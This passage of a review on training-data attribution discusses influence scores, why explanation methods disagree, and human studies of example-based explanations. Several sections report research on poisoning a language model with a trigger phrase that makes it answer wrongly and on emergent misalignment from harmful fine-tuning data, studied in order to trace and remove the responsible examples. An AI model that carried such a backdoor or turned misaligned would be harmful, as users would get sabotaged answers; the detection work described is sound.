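By information loss, the second copy adds 0.35 to the first copy's 0.20, so it counts for more than the first. By information gain, it adds only 0.20 to the first copy's 0.35. An account of what caused the prediction must include both copies, because removing only one has little effect. One copy is enough to show a reader what the model learned from. A list could serve both purposes by showing one photograph from each cluster and stating the effect of removing the whole cluster.

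Building a list one example at a time guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible information gain. There is no such guarantee for information loss, because an example's contribution can grow as the list gets longer.

Tailor and colleagues tested both scores by removing the chosen examples, retraining and counting how many correct predictions became wrong. On pictures of clothing, removing the examples chosen with their scores made more predictions wrong than removing those chosen with any other method. On CIFAR-10, TRAK was almost as good, and on a text task a refined version of K-FAC was better for small sets. They also trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, chosen to suit a group of 500 test images. Accuracy was 35.3% with information gain, 30.8% with random images and 15.7% with TRAK. Much of TRAK's shortfall came from choosing too many images from some classes.

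Once the network is trained, neither score uses the training labels. A mislabelled photograph therefore counts as much as a correctly labelled one, and the scores do not show whether an example supports or opposes the prediction.

### Can random examples beat the most influential ones?

Schoenegger and Roth compared several of these rules on three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on instructions and answers, then chose examples for 1,000 queries from 86,600 candidates. They ranked the candidates with DataInf, which approximates influence functions; LESS, which measures gradient similarity; and BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words.

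Their score measures how well a weighted sum of the chosen examples' gradients reproduces the query's gradient. It is the average squared length of the query's gradient divided by the average squared error, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the error is as large as the gradient, and each additional 10 dB means a squared error ten times smaller. The table gives the scores for lists of ten examples. The facility location rule here chose from the 100 highest-ranked candidates and gave coverage and rank equal weight.

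| How the ten examples were chosen | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| AIDE, without its use of labels | −20.7 | −20.4 | 22.1 |
| DIVINE | −17.3 | −19.6 | 23.8 |
| Facility location | −20.3 | −20.2 | 30.0 |
| At random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

With DataInf and LESS, random examples scored far better than the most influential ones, and the least influential scored best. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the most influential examples are, on average, less relevant to the query than random ones.

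### Where the negative scores come from

A reconstruction of all zeros scores 0 dB. Ordinary least squares can always set every weight to zero, so it never scores lower. The negative scores are possible only because Schoenegger and Roth require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which lets a reader interpret them as shares. They first fit the weights without these conditions, then replace them with the nearest weights that satisfy both.

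This replacement can give a good list a low score. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the two chosen gradients are (10, 0) and (0, 1). The first chosen gradient points in exactly the right direction but is ten times too long, so weights of 0.1 and 0 reproduce the query's gradient perfectly. The nearest permitted weights, 0.55 and 0.45, give (5.5, 0.45) and a score of −13 dB. Even the best permitted weights, about 0.11 and 0.89, score only 1 dB.

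Gradient length probably explains much of the table too. A score of −22 dB means the squared error is about 160 times the squared length of the query's gradient. A weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 cannot be longer than the longest gradient on the list, so the top-ranked lists must typically have included gradients more than ten times as long as the query's. Ten very short gradients would score close to 0 dB even if they had nothing to do with the query. The least influential examples may have come first only because their gradients were short.

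In an appendix, Schoenegger and Roth report that using other constraints, or none, made no substantial difference to the rankings in preliminary experiments. They give statistics about the weights but no scores, so the size of any difference is unknown. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the case of a single example. If its weight can take any value, the fraction of the squared length left unexplained is 1 − cos², where cos is the gradient cosine. An example must then score better the further its cosine is from zero, so the example that a gradient-similarity ranking treats as least influential should score worst on this test.

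The positive scores do not have this problem. A score of 22 dB means the squared error is 0.6% of the gradient's squared length, and 30 dB means 0.1%. Some queries probably had near-copies among the candidates. Facility location improved the word-overlap lists by about 8 dB, which is good evidence that varying the list helped reproduce the gradient. But Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that these examples may have had little or no influence during training.

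### Does the score predict the effect of training?

Schoenegger and Roth also gave each model one more training step on the chosen examples. They measured how much more likely this made the model's original answer than a step on random examples did. Across all lists, the rank correlation between this effect and the reconstruction score was only 0.09, but it was 0.58 among lists that scored above 0 dB.

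The second figure is less encouraging when the results are separated by ranking method. Above 0 dB, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.53 for word-overlap lists, depending on the model. For lists from DataInf and LESS, it was −0.06 to −0.42, so better reconstruction tended to go with less support for the answer. Even the positive correlations concern how the examples would change the finished model, which may differ from how they changed it during training. A text that the model has already learned thoroughly may have little further effect on it, even if the answer originally depended on that text.

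## Why do explanations of the same prediction disagree?

Two sensible methods can pick different exemplars for the same prediction, and so can the same method applied to a retrained copy of the model. Methods that score parts of the input have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six such methods that found median rank correlations below 0.5, and argues that a disagreement means little until we know whether both methods calculate the same quantity.

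There are three main reasons why two explanations may disagree:

- **They answer different questions.** Both can then be right. To check, write out each question in full, including which output it concerns and what would have to change.
- **The question has several valid answers.** Two different mixtures may reconstruct a query equally well, for example. To check, repeat the method with changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, and see how far the answer moves.
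- **One of them is wrong.** To check, find an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, such as retraining without certain examples.

### One patient and two doctors

Crabbé and colleagues trained their model of prostate cancer deaths on American patients, then considered what would happen if British doctors used it. The British patients were generally older and at an earlier stage of the disease. In this scenario, an American doctor and a British doctor explain the model's predictions with SimplEx mixtures. Each doctor uses a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country and knows the model's prediction and the true outcome for each patient.

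A model makes a wrong prediction about a British patient. An American doctor sees exemplars with very similar features, all of which the model classified correctly, so the prediction looks sound. A British doctor sees that the model misclassified the most relevant exemplar and therefore has reason to doubt the prediction.

Both mixtures can be right. If both fit closely, they show where the model places the patient and give nearly the same logits. The conflict comes from the true outcomes, which SimplEx does not use. The American and British corpora each show how well the model did on similar patients from that country. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that only the British corpus matters here, because similar patients in the two countries can have different outcomes.

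The doctors could check this by comparing the residuals, since one corpus may not cover this patient well. If both residuals are small, the doctors should rely on the corpus that matches the patient's circumstances.

For another misclassified British patient, the model had also misclassified most of the exemplars in each corpus, which was a warning that this prediction might also be wrong. But both cases were chosen from the model's mistakes, so they can't show how often such exemplars would cast doubt on a correct prediction.

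### The answer or the reasoning?

Influence scores can disagree because they measure effects on different outputs. Li and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing with logistic regression, a model simple enough that they could calculate the effects directly. They compared rankings by Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

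| Two questions about the same training examples | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|
| Effect on the loss, or on the class's lead over its closest rival | 0.75 |
| Effect on the loss, or on the class's logit | 0.41 |
| Removing an example, or giving it much more weight | 0.77 |
| Taking one more training step, or re-optimising the model | 0.04 |

The loss and the logit can rank training examples differently because an example may affect every class at once. Suppose removing a photograph from the training set lowers the logits of all species by 1. The logit for "clay-coloured sparrow" changes, but its probability and the loss stay the same.

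This matters even more for a language model, whose output has many parts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. They gave 500 questions a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. They then ranked the training examples with several influence methods and measured how well each ranking picked out the altered examples. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.10.

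The methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers when they measured effects on the final answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured effects on the text of the explanation. The order reversed for the swapped explanations, where the gradient dot product scored 0.60 using the explanation's text and 0.24 using the answer's lead over its closest rival. Someone who asks which training examples led to a response should therefore specify whether they mean the answer or the reasoning.

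### Retraining to find the wrong answer

If two methods address the same question and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that could help identify the error. They added 500 poisoned examples that taught the model to answer incorrectly when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. The trigger worked on 80.9% of the test questions.

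They then removed the 10% of training examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. With TracIn, which adds up gradient products from several points in training, the trigger's success rate fell to 5.3% when the scores measured effects on the answer's logit. Removing all the poisoned examples gave almost the same rate, 5.0%. The gradient dot product, TRAK and LESS found few of the poisoned examples, and removing the examples they ranked highest left the rate near its original level.

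If we read each list as an explanation of what caused the wrong answers, TracIn's list was right and the others were mostly wrong. This is possibly because the model had already learned the poisoned examples by the end of training, so their final gradients were small. But the experiment tested groups of about 500 examples, so it cannot settle a disagreement about which single example mattered most.

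### Gradients and concept directions

Kowal and colleagues also compared scores from influence functions, Concept Influence, and two faster versions of Concept Influence that don't use gradients (Projection Difference and Vector Filter) in their experiments on emergent misalignment.

Scores from influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, all except medical advice. The three methods that use the concept's direction almost always correlated more strongly with one another than the two that don't use gradients did with influence functions.

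Even 0.45 is a low correlation for these datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, so two methods that ranked every harmful example above every harmless one, but ordered the examples within each group at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.75.

Kowal and colleagues conclude that the two families measure fundamentally different kinds of influence. Gradient-based methods estimate how reweighting an example would change the model, while the faster methods measure how well an example matches the concept before fine-tuning. Concept Influence combines features of both, since it uses gradients but measures influence on a concept instead of an answer. The split therefore seems to reflect both what each method targets and how it calculates the result.

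Influence functions measure how training examples affect the answer's wording. Concept Influence did better in the retraining tests, but this does not show that influence functions were wrong about the wording. Testing that would require retraining the model without the examples that influence functions ranked highest, then measuring how likely it was to give that particular answer.

### Rankings that run backwards

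Schoenegger and Roth tested how well one attribution method's scores predict another's rankings in language models. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training texts and used one method's scores to predict which text the other method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same family, such as those based on gradients. Across families, only word-overlap methods paired with embedding models exceeded 65%.

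Puzzlingly, gradient similarity scores predicted well which texts influence functions selected, even though the two methods' rankings had almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual texts but not on the full ranking.

But Kendall's correlation also measures how often two rankings put pairs in the same order, and rankings that agree on 75% of pairs have a correlation of 0.5. The two results can differ this much only because the test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight may be negative. A method that ranked every text in reverse order would then appear to predict perfectly. The rankings probably agreed in some cases and were reversed in others, so the correlations cancelled out in the average.

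A reversed ranking is the most serious disagreement for a reader, because a text that supports the answer according to one method opposes it according to the other. A simple check is to score a copy of the query labeled with the model's own output. Both methods should score it as strong support, since training on it would make that output more likely. If one method scores it as opposition, the sign of that method's scores is probably wrong.

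Agreement doesn't prove that a list is right either. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared attribution methods for models that generate images. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method ranked skateboarding scenes highest, even though some of the methods compared only how the pictures looked and didn't use the model that generated the image.

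### Different training runs

Even with one method and one training set, random choices made in training can change the list of influential examples. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They changed only the random starting parameters between runs, then compared the influence scores for 200 test images. The table shows the average rank correlation between runs and the overlap between their highest-scoring tenths of the training images, which would be about 10% by chance.

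| Method | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 62% |

Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of removal directly, so its low correlation does not come from a poor approximation. The networks were at least 95% accurate, and removing one image in a thousand probably had little effect on most predictions, which would make much of the ranking noise.

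A stable method can still perform poorly. Representer points, gradient cosine and the gradient dot product were among the most stable methods, but they were the worst at finding deliberately poisoned examples. Averaging scores over several model states made all the methods more stable, and averaged TracIn scores were the best at finding the poisoned examples.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates two sources of randomness. Retraining on the same data can produce a different model, and the attribution method may also make random choices. Running the method twice on one trained model isolates the second source. If the scores differ between those runs, the method is imprecise and its scores need averaging. If they differ only between models, each model's scores may be correct for that model.

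*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares two training runs that differed only in the order of the first two images of one class. One of the two images got a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Both scores may be accurate for their own runs, but they make it hard to say whether the image matters in general.

Averaging many training runs does not always give a single answer. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful training examples. Removing one raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every time, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs, so the average effect is the same. Someone who trains one model will probably gain more by removing the first, but someone who trains many and keeps the best will gain more by removing the second.

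Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar split when they ranked random groups of training examples by their effects over many runs. Of the groups in the top tenth for changing the average output, 8% on one dataset and 11% on MNIST were also in the top tenth for changing the output's variance. Chance alone would give 10%, so a list of examples that explains the typical prediction may not help explain why the prediction varies.

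Panda and colleagues propose a statistical test of influence that checks whether removing an example changes the result by more than retraining on the same data does. If it doesn't, the order of the examples on the list means little. Larger groups may pass this test even when single examples fail it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that, in small language models, the contributions of whole subject areas were mostly similar across random starting values and data orders. "The model relied on medical texts" may therefore be a more dependable explanation than a list of three particular texts.

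### Different models

Two models can reach the same answer in different ways. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the language models XLM-R and RoBERTa on identical data, and both gave the correct label for the same input. Their method, LACOAT, returned a large, varied cluster of training words for XLM-R, many of them about finance and economics, and a small cluster of mostly units of measurement for RoBERTa.

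These explanations don't contradict each other, because they describe different models. But the difference between them may come partly from LACOAT, which clusters each model's representations separately and uses a random sample of 20 occurrences of each word. Drawing a new sample for RoBERTa and clustering again would help test this. If the input still falls in a cluster of measurement units, the difference more likely comes from the models.

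Sparse autoencoders need the same check. Their training also starts from random values, so two autoencoders trained on the same representations can divide them into different concepts. If a concept appears in only one of the two, an explanation that depends on it may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

Influential training examples vary between models too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained several language models on the same harmful datasets. All of them became misaligned, but the most and least influential examples were not the same for every model. Agreement was not clearly higher within a model family than between families. We can't separate real differences between the models from errors in the estimates without retraining to measure each example's true effect.

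### Different probe datasets

Many methods that explain a model with named concepts need a separate set of labelled images, called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and got very different results.

First, they fitted a formula that predicted the classifier's output from the objects labelled in each image. For hockey arenas, the most important concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Next, they labelled 123 of the network's neurons with the concept each responded to most strongly. Of these, 60 had very different labels with the two datasets, including one that was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

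They also found two directions in representation space for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two datasets. Each direction could be used to recognise its concept well within its own dataset, but the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 0 means a right angle.

If two probe datasets give different directions for the same concept, the prediction's sensitivity to that concept can change sign. For example, if the gradient of the class's probability is (1, −1), a direction of (1, 0) gives a sensitivity of 1, while a direction of (0, 1) gives −1. The concept would then appear to support the prediction with one dataset and oppose it with the other.

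Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations disagree because the datasets' contents differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. A direction for "dog" might partly represent lawns or sofas if these often appear with dogs in one dataset.

Testing each direction on the other dataset would help show whether this has happened. If both directions detect dogs in both datasets, the concept has more than one workable direction, and an explanation should report the range of sensitivities. If one fails outside its own dataset, it probably represents something other than "dog". The fitted formula can be tested by checking how well it predicts the classifier's output on images like those the classifier trained on. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data for the same reason.

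### Conflict within one explanation

Exemplars in a single set can also conflict, either because they have different labels or because some of them count against the prediction. Such conflict can indicate that the prediction is ambiguous, but whether it does depends on how the method chose the set.

Influence functions normally find training examples that oppose a prediction, even when the prediction is clear, because supporting and opposing influences balance at a minimum of the training loss. If removing only a few examples would reverse the prediction, that is a better sign of ambiguity.

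Mixed labels are more informative among nearest neighbours, provided the method ignores labels when it measures closeness. They may mean that the model has not separated the classes around the query. If the closest neighbours of the birdwatcher's photograph are two clay-coloured sparrows and two Brewer's sparrows, the network may have little basis for choosing between the two species. But one of the neighbours could have the wrong label, so someone should look at the photographs before attributing the mixed labels to the query. Gradient cosine tends to hide this kind of conflict because it favours examples with the predicted label.

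With mixtures, exemplars can conflict simply because of which solution the method found. In the example of the four sparrows at the corners of a square, the two birds in one exact pair were the same species, but those in the other exact pair were not. A conflicting exemplar is better evidence of ambiguity if every equally good mixture has to include it.

Exemplars can also agree with one another but conflict with the prediction. Yu and colleagues give an example from a model that labels parts of speech. The model wrongly gave a word the noun label, which is separate from the label for plural nouns, but most of the words in the cluster that LACOAT returned were plural nouns. This mismatch could have alerted a reader to the mistake.

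To measure whether such conflicts predict mistakes, one can use labelled photographs that the model did not train on. Suppose 800 of 1,000 photographs have neighbours that all share one label, and the model misclassifies 24 of those 800, or 3%. If it also misclassifies 50 of the 200 whose neighbours have mixed labels, or 25%, mixed labels are a useful warning. If the error rate is 3% in both groups, the birdwatcher can ignore mixed labels.

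## Do people read sets of examples correctly?

Examples with mixed labels can warn a birdwatcher that a prediction may be wrong only if the birdwatcher notices the labels and takes them as a reason for doubt. Researchers have measured whether people like such explanations, whether they can predict the model's answer from them, and whether they make better decisions with them. An explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another. A birdwatcher could enjoy seeing three photographs and correctly infer that the program will answer "clay-coloured sparrow", yet fail to notice that the answer is wrong.

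### Which property does an example stand for?

*Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (Mann, 2024) applies the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of examples to image classifiers. Elgin's standard case is a paint company's sample card. The card is meant to show its colour, so in Elgin's terms it exemplifies the colour, while its irrelevant properties, such as size and shape, are inert. Buyers can tell which property the card is meant to show because it has few others and they know what such cards are for.

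Training photographs are harder to read, because they have many more properties and nothing marks the ones the network used. People tend to rely on what they already know, so they would probably pick out a robin's red breast even if the network relied on a watermark. They must also judge whether the property is common to all the images that the network calls robins or to only a few, which the photograph itself does not show.

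Even with more photographs, people can read the examples in different ways. Mann suggests that three robins with grey, olive and brown backs can show that all three colours are typical for the network. But someone looking for what the birds have in common would conclude that back colour doesn't matter. The two readings lead to different predictions for a bird with a blue back.

Elgin uses the term "stage setting" for anything that helps a viewer pick out the relevant property, such as an arrow in a field guide or a comparison with a similar species. Mann reserves the word "exemplar" for examples with enough stage setting and calls the rest "samples". By that standard, most training photographs used as explanations are samples. This account suggests that people will often misread plain sets of photographs and that contrasts and highlighting should help, but Mann did not test it on people.

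### Liking an explanation

Crabbé and colleagues asked ten clinicians for their opinions of one SimplEx explanation. The model had predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. SimplEx represented Joe as a mixture of 66% Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% Max, who had survived. The clinicians rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
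|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Making the weights equal loses valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the comparison patients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, the prediction for Joe would be in doubt | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The clinicians agreed most strongly about knowing which features mattered, which fits Mann's account. They were divided on choosing the corpus, one of SimplEx's main selling points. But even if these ten were a random sample of clinicians, agreement by six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The study also had only one case and no comparison group, and the clinicians made no decisions. Its results can help identify which features of SimplEx deserve a proper trial, but not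 whether SimplEx improves care.

Yu and colleagues had four annotators rate 50 explanations from LACOAT, which shows a cluster of training words or sentences related to the query. In the combined ratings, the cluster helped people understand the prediction in 44 cases, made no difference in 6 and never hindered them. ChatGPT's summaries of the clusters did worse, helping in 17 cases, making no difference in 29 and hindering in 4. An appendix instead describes 100 samples and three annotators, so the size of the study is unclear.

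The model was wrong in 22 of the 50 cases, and the annotators rated the cluster as helpful in 17 of those 22. The cluster may have exposed the mistake, or it may have made the mistake seem reasonable. To find out, one would have to hide the correct label and ask people whether to accept the prediction.

Yu and colleagues also had four evaluators rank LACOAT against two other methods. On average, the evaluators ranked it at least as high as both of the others for 89% of the samples. However, that figure includes ties, and LACOAT showed explanations from three layers of the model while each of the others showed one.

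A larger project, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), compared people's opinions with their performance in 19 studies. Each study had 50 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The studies tested two methods that colour the important parts of a photograph, GradCAM and BagNet, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

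Participants rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good". Their average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their scores on the task, and several said they had expected to do better. Even so, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people value explanations more when mistakes would be more serious.

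### Predicting the model

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested six prototype networks and one method for finding concepts. They used photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs and their wild relatives. Participants, also from Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a qualification test. They then did three tasks:

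- They judged whether a highlighted prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of its subject.
- They compared the prototype with the region it matched in a new photograph and judged whether the two showed similar things.
- They saw a photograph with its ten best-matching prototypes and guessed which class the network had chosen.

The table gives the results for the five networks that went through all three tasks.

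| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype similar to matched region | Network's choice guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People could usually predict the network's choice even though most of the matches did not look similar to them, probably because the prototypes came with class numbers and confidence scores. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12 and have high scores, a participant can answer "12" without looking at the pictures. The task shows that people can work out the network's choice from these numbers, but not that they understand why each prototype received its score. A version with the numbers but no pictures would show how much the pictures add.

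ProtoPool did worst partly because each of its prototypes can belong to several classes. It also spreads its decisions over many prototypes. When Davoodi and colleagues removed all but the ten strongest, only 12% of its decisions on the bird photographs stayed the same. For the guessing task, they used only photographs on which the ten strongest prototypes led to the network's original decision. The high scores in the last column therefore come from cases where a short explanation had a good chance of working.

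The low similarity ratings are less surprising given how the networks learn. Each photograph has to be closer to the right class's prototypes than to those of other classes, but the match does not have to be close. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with only one prototype for each of seven kinds of animal. It was about 88% accurate, even though its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched.

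Kim and colleagues found a similar gap. For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings correlated at 0.06 with the network's scores. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies, neither statistically different from zero. People who judge a match by eye are therefore using a different measure of similarity from the network's.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In one HIVE task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The bird species were unnamed, so participants could not rely on knowledge of birds. The table shows how often they believed the predictions.

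| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an answer you have already been given. But the study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so the figures do not show that the explanations raised trust. ProtoPNet's 53.6% is also too close to half to show that people leaned toward believing or rejecting its wrong predictions. Its explanations did help somewhat, since people believed correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

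In their main task, Kim and colleagues asked participants to compare four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and choose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25%. Participants scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet, but this version included only photographs that the network had classified correctly. With GradCAM, they scored 71.2% when the network was right and 26.4%, about what guessing would give, when it was wrong.

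Davoodi and colleagues object that participants in HIVE didn't see ProtoPNet's similarity scores and saw the prototypes grouped by class, which is not how the network uses them. They also consider HIVE's rectangular boxes misleading, because a box can include parts of the bird when the strongest match is in the background. These are fair objections to treating HIVE as a test of whether people understand the full calculation. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations after pilot studies, and a birdwatcher using a real program would probably see a simplified explanation too.

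### Neighbours from several classes

Exemplars that all come from the predicted class can make a wrong answer look convincing, as with gradient cosine. Someone who sees only Caspian terns, for example, may not realise that other terns look just as similar to the query.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (*PCNN*, 2023) tested whether showing examples from other classes helps people judge a prediction. They recruited 60 non-experts from their own institution. Thirty-three saw each bird photograph with its five nearest neighbours from the predicted species. The other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the classifier's five most probable species. Each person decided whether to accept the predicted species for 30 photographs from a pool in which half the predictions were wrong.

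The last row of the table is an illustration that applies the same acceptance and rejection rates to the classifier's usual error rate of 11.4%.

| Outcome | Five neighbours from one species | One neighbour from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right decisions in the study | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Right decisions at the usual error rate | 83.2% | 76.3% |

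Mixed sets made people more sceptical of all predictions, but especially of wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions grew from 13 to 29 percentage points, so people probably also became better at telling the two apart. This is good evidence that the choice of exemplars affects trust, but no group saw the label alone, so it does not show that exemplars from one class raise trust above what the label alone would produce. Nguyen and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which nearest neighbours improved people's decisions.

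Whether mixed sets lead to better decisions depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the study, where the classifier's mistakes were common, people made more correct decisions with mixed sets. At the classifier's usual error rate, they would make fewer, and accepting every prediction would be correct 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way, mixed sets would produce more correct decisions only when more than about 29% of predictions were wrong.

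Among 1,000 predictions at the usual error rate, people with mixed sets would catch about 31 more errors but reject about 99 more correct answers. Mixed sets would therefore be better overall only if missing an error were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, as it might be in medicine. A program could show several classes only when its prediction was uncertain, much as AIDE does for ambiguous cases, but this study did not test that.

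In this study, the neighbours also helped compute the prediction. A second network compared the query with the nearest neighbour from each of the ten most probable species, and the system multiplied the resulting scores by the original classifier's probabilities. This raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The mixed sets therefore showed some of the comparisons behind the answer, but not the second network's scores or how the original classifier chose its candidates.

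### Pointing to the part that mattered

Highlighting can also guide how people read an example. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) showed 163 people 24 photographs that a network had misclassified and 8 it had classified correctly, each with a similar training photograph. For half of the errors, boxes marked an important region of the misclassified photograph and a matching region of the training photograph. People rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct.

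The boxes made no difference when the label was clearly wrong (average ratings were 1.37 with them and 1.38 without), but they made more debatable errors seem less wrong. For example, the network had labelled a pie decorated with lemons "lemon", and the boxes drew attention to the fruit. In one of the two sets of images, the boxes raised the average rating for debatable errors from 2.83 to 3.04.

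Kenny and colleagues consider this an appropriate adjustment, because the picture did contain lemons. Highlighting can help people see why a network gave an answer and so make them more forgiving of it. That is useful for understanding the network but may be harmful if the user's job is to catch errors.

The evidence for this effect is weak. It comes from only four images, which Kenny and colleagues singled out after seeing the ratings. The reported p-value of 0.036 came from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. They also report that boxed images in one set were rated higher than those in the other, but the images themselves differed, so the boxes may not be the reason.

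Every group in the study saw exemplars, so the study measured only what highlighting added. Kenny and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by two of them, in which the exemplars themselves changed how correct people judged misclassifications to be.

### When someone has manipulated the ranking

People can also read a list of examples correctly and still be misled if someone has manipulated which examples appear on it. In 2024, Yadav and colleagues showed that a person who trains a model can manipulate its influence rankings. A company that pays data suppliers according to influence might push a supplier's examples down the list to pay less, and a company under investigation might hide the examples behind a harmful prediction.

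Recalculating the scores may not reveal the manipulation, because they can be correct for the model the company trained. An auditor with access to the data could train another model and compare the rankings, but a mismatch would not prove manipulation. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that influence rankings can change completely between training runs, even when nobody manipulates them. A stronger check is to remove the highest-ranked examples as a group, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing random groups of the same size.

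Ordinary users can't do any of this. They see a few photographs or texts that seem relevant, and a manipulated list can look just as convincing as a genuine one. If the company that supplies the list benefits from what it shows, the list should count as weak evidence until someone independent has tested it.
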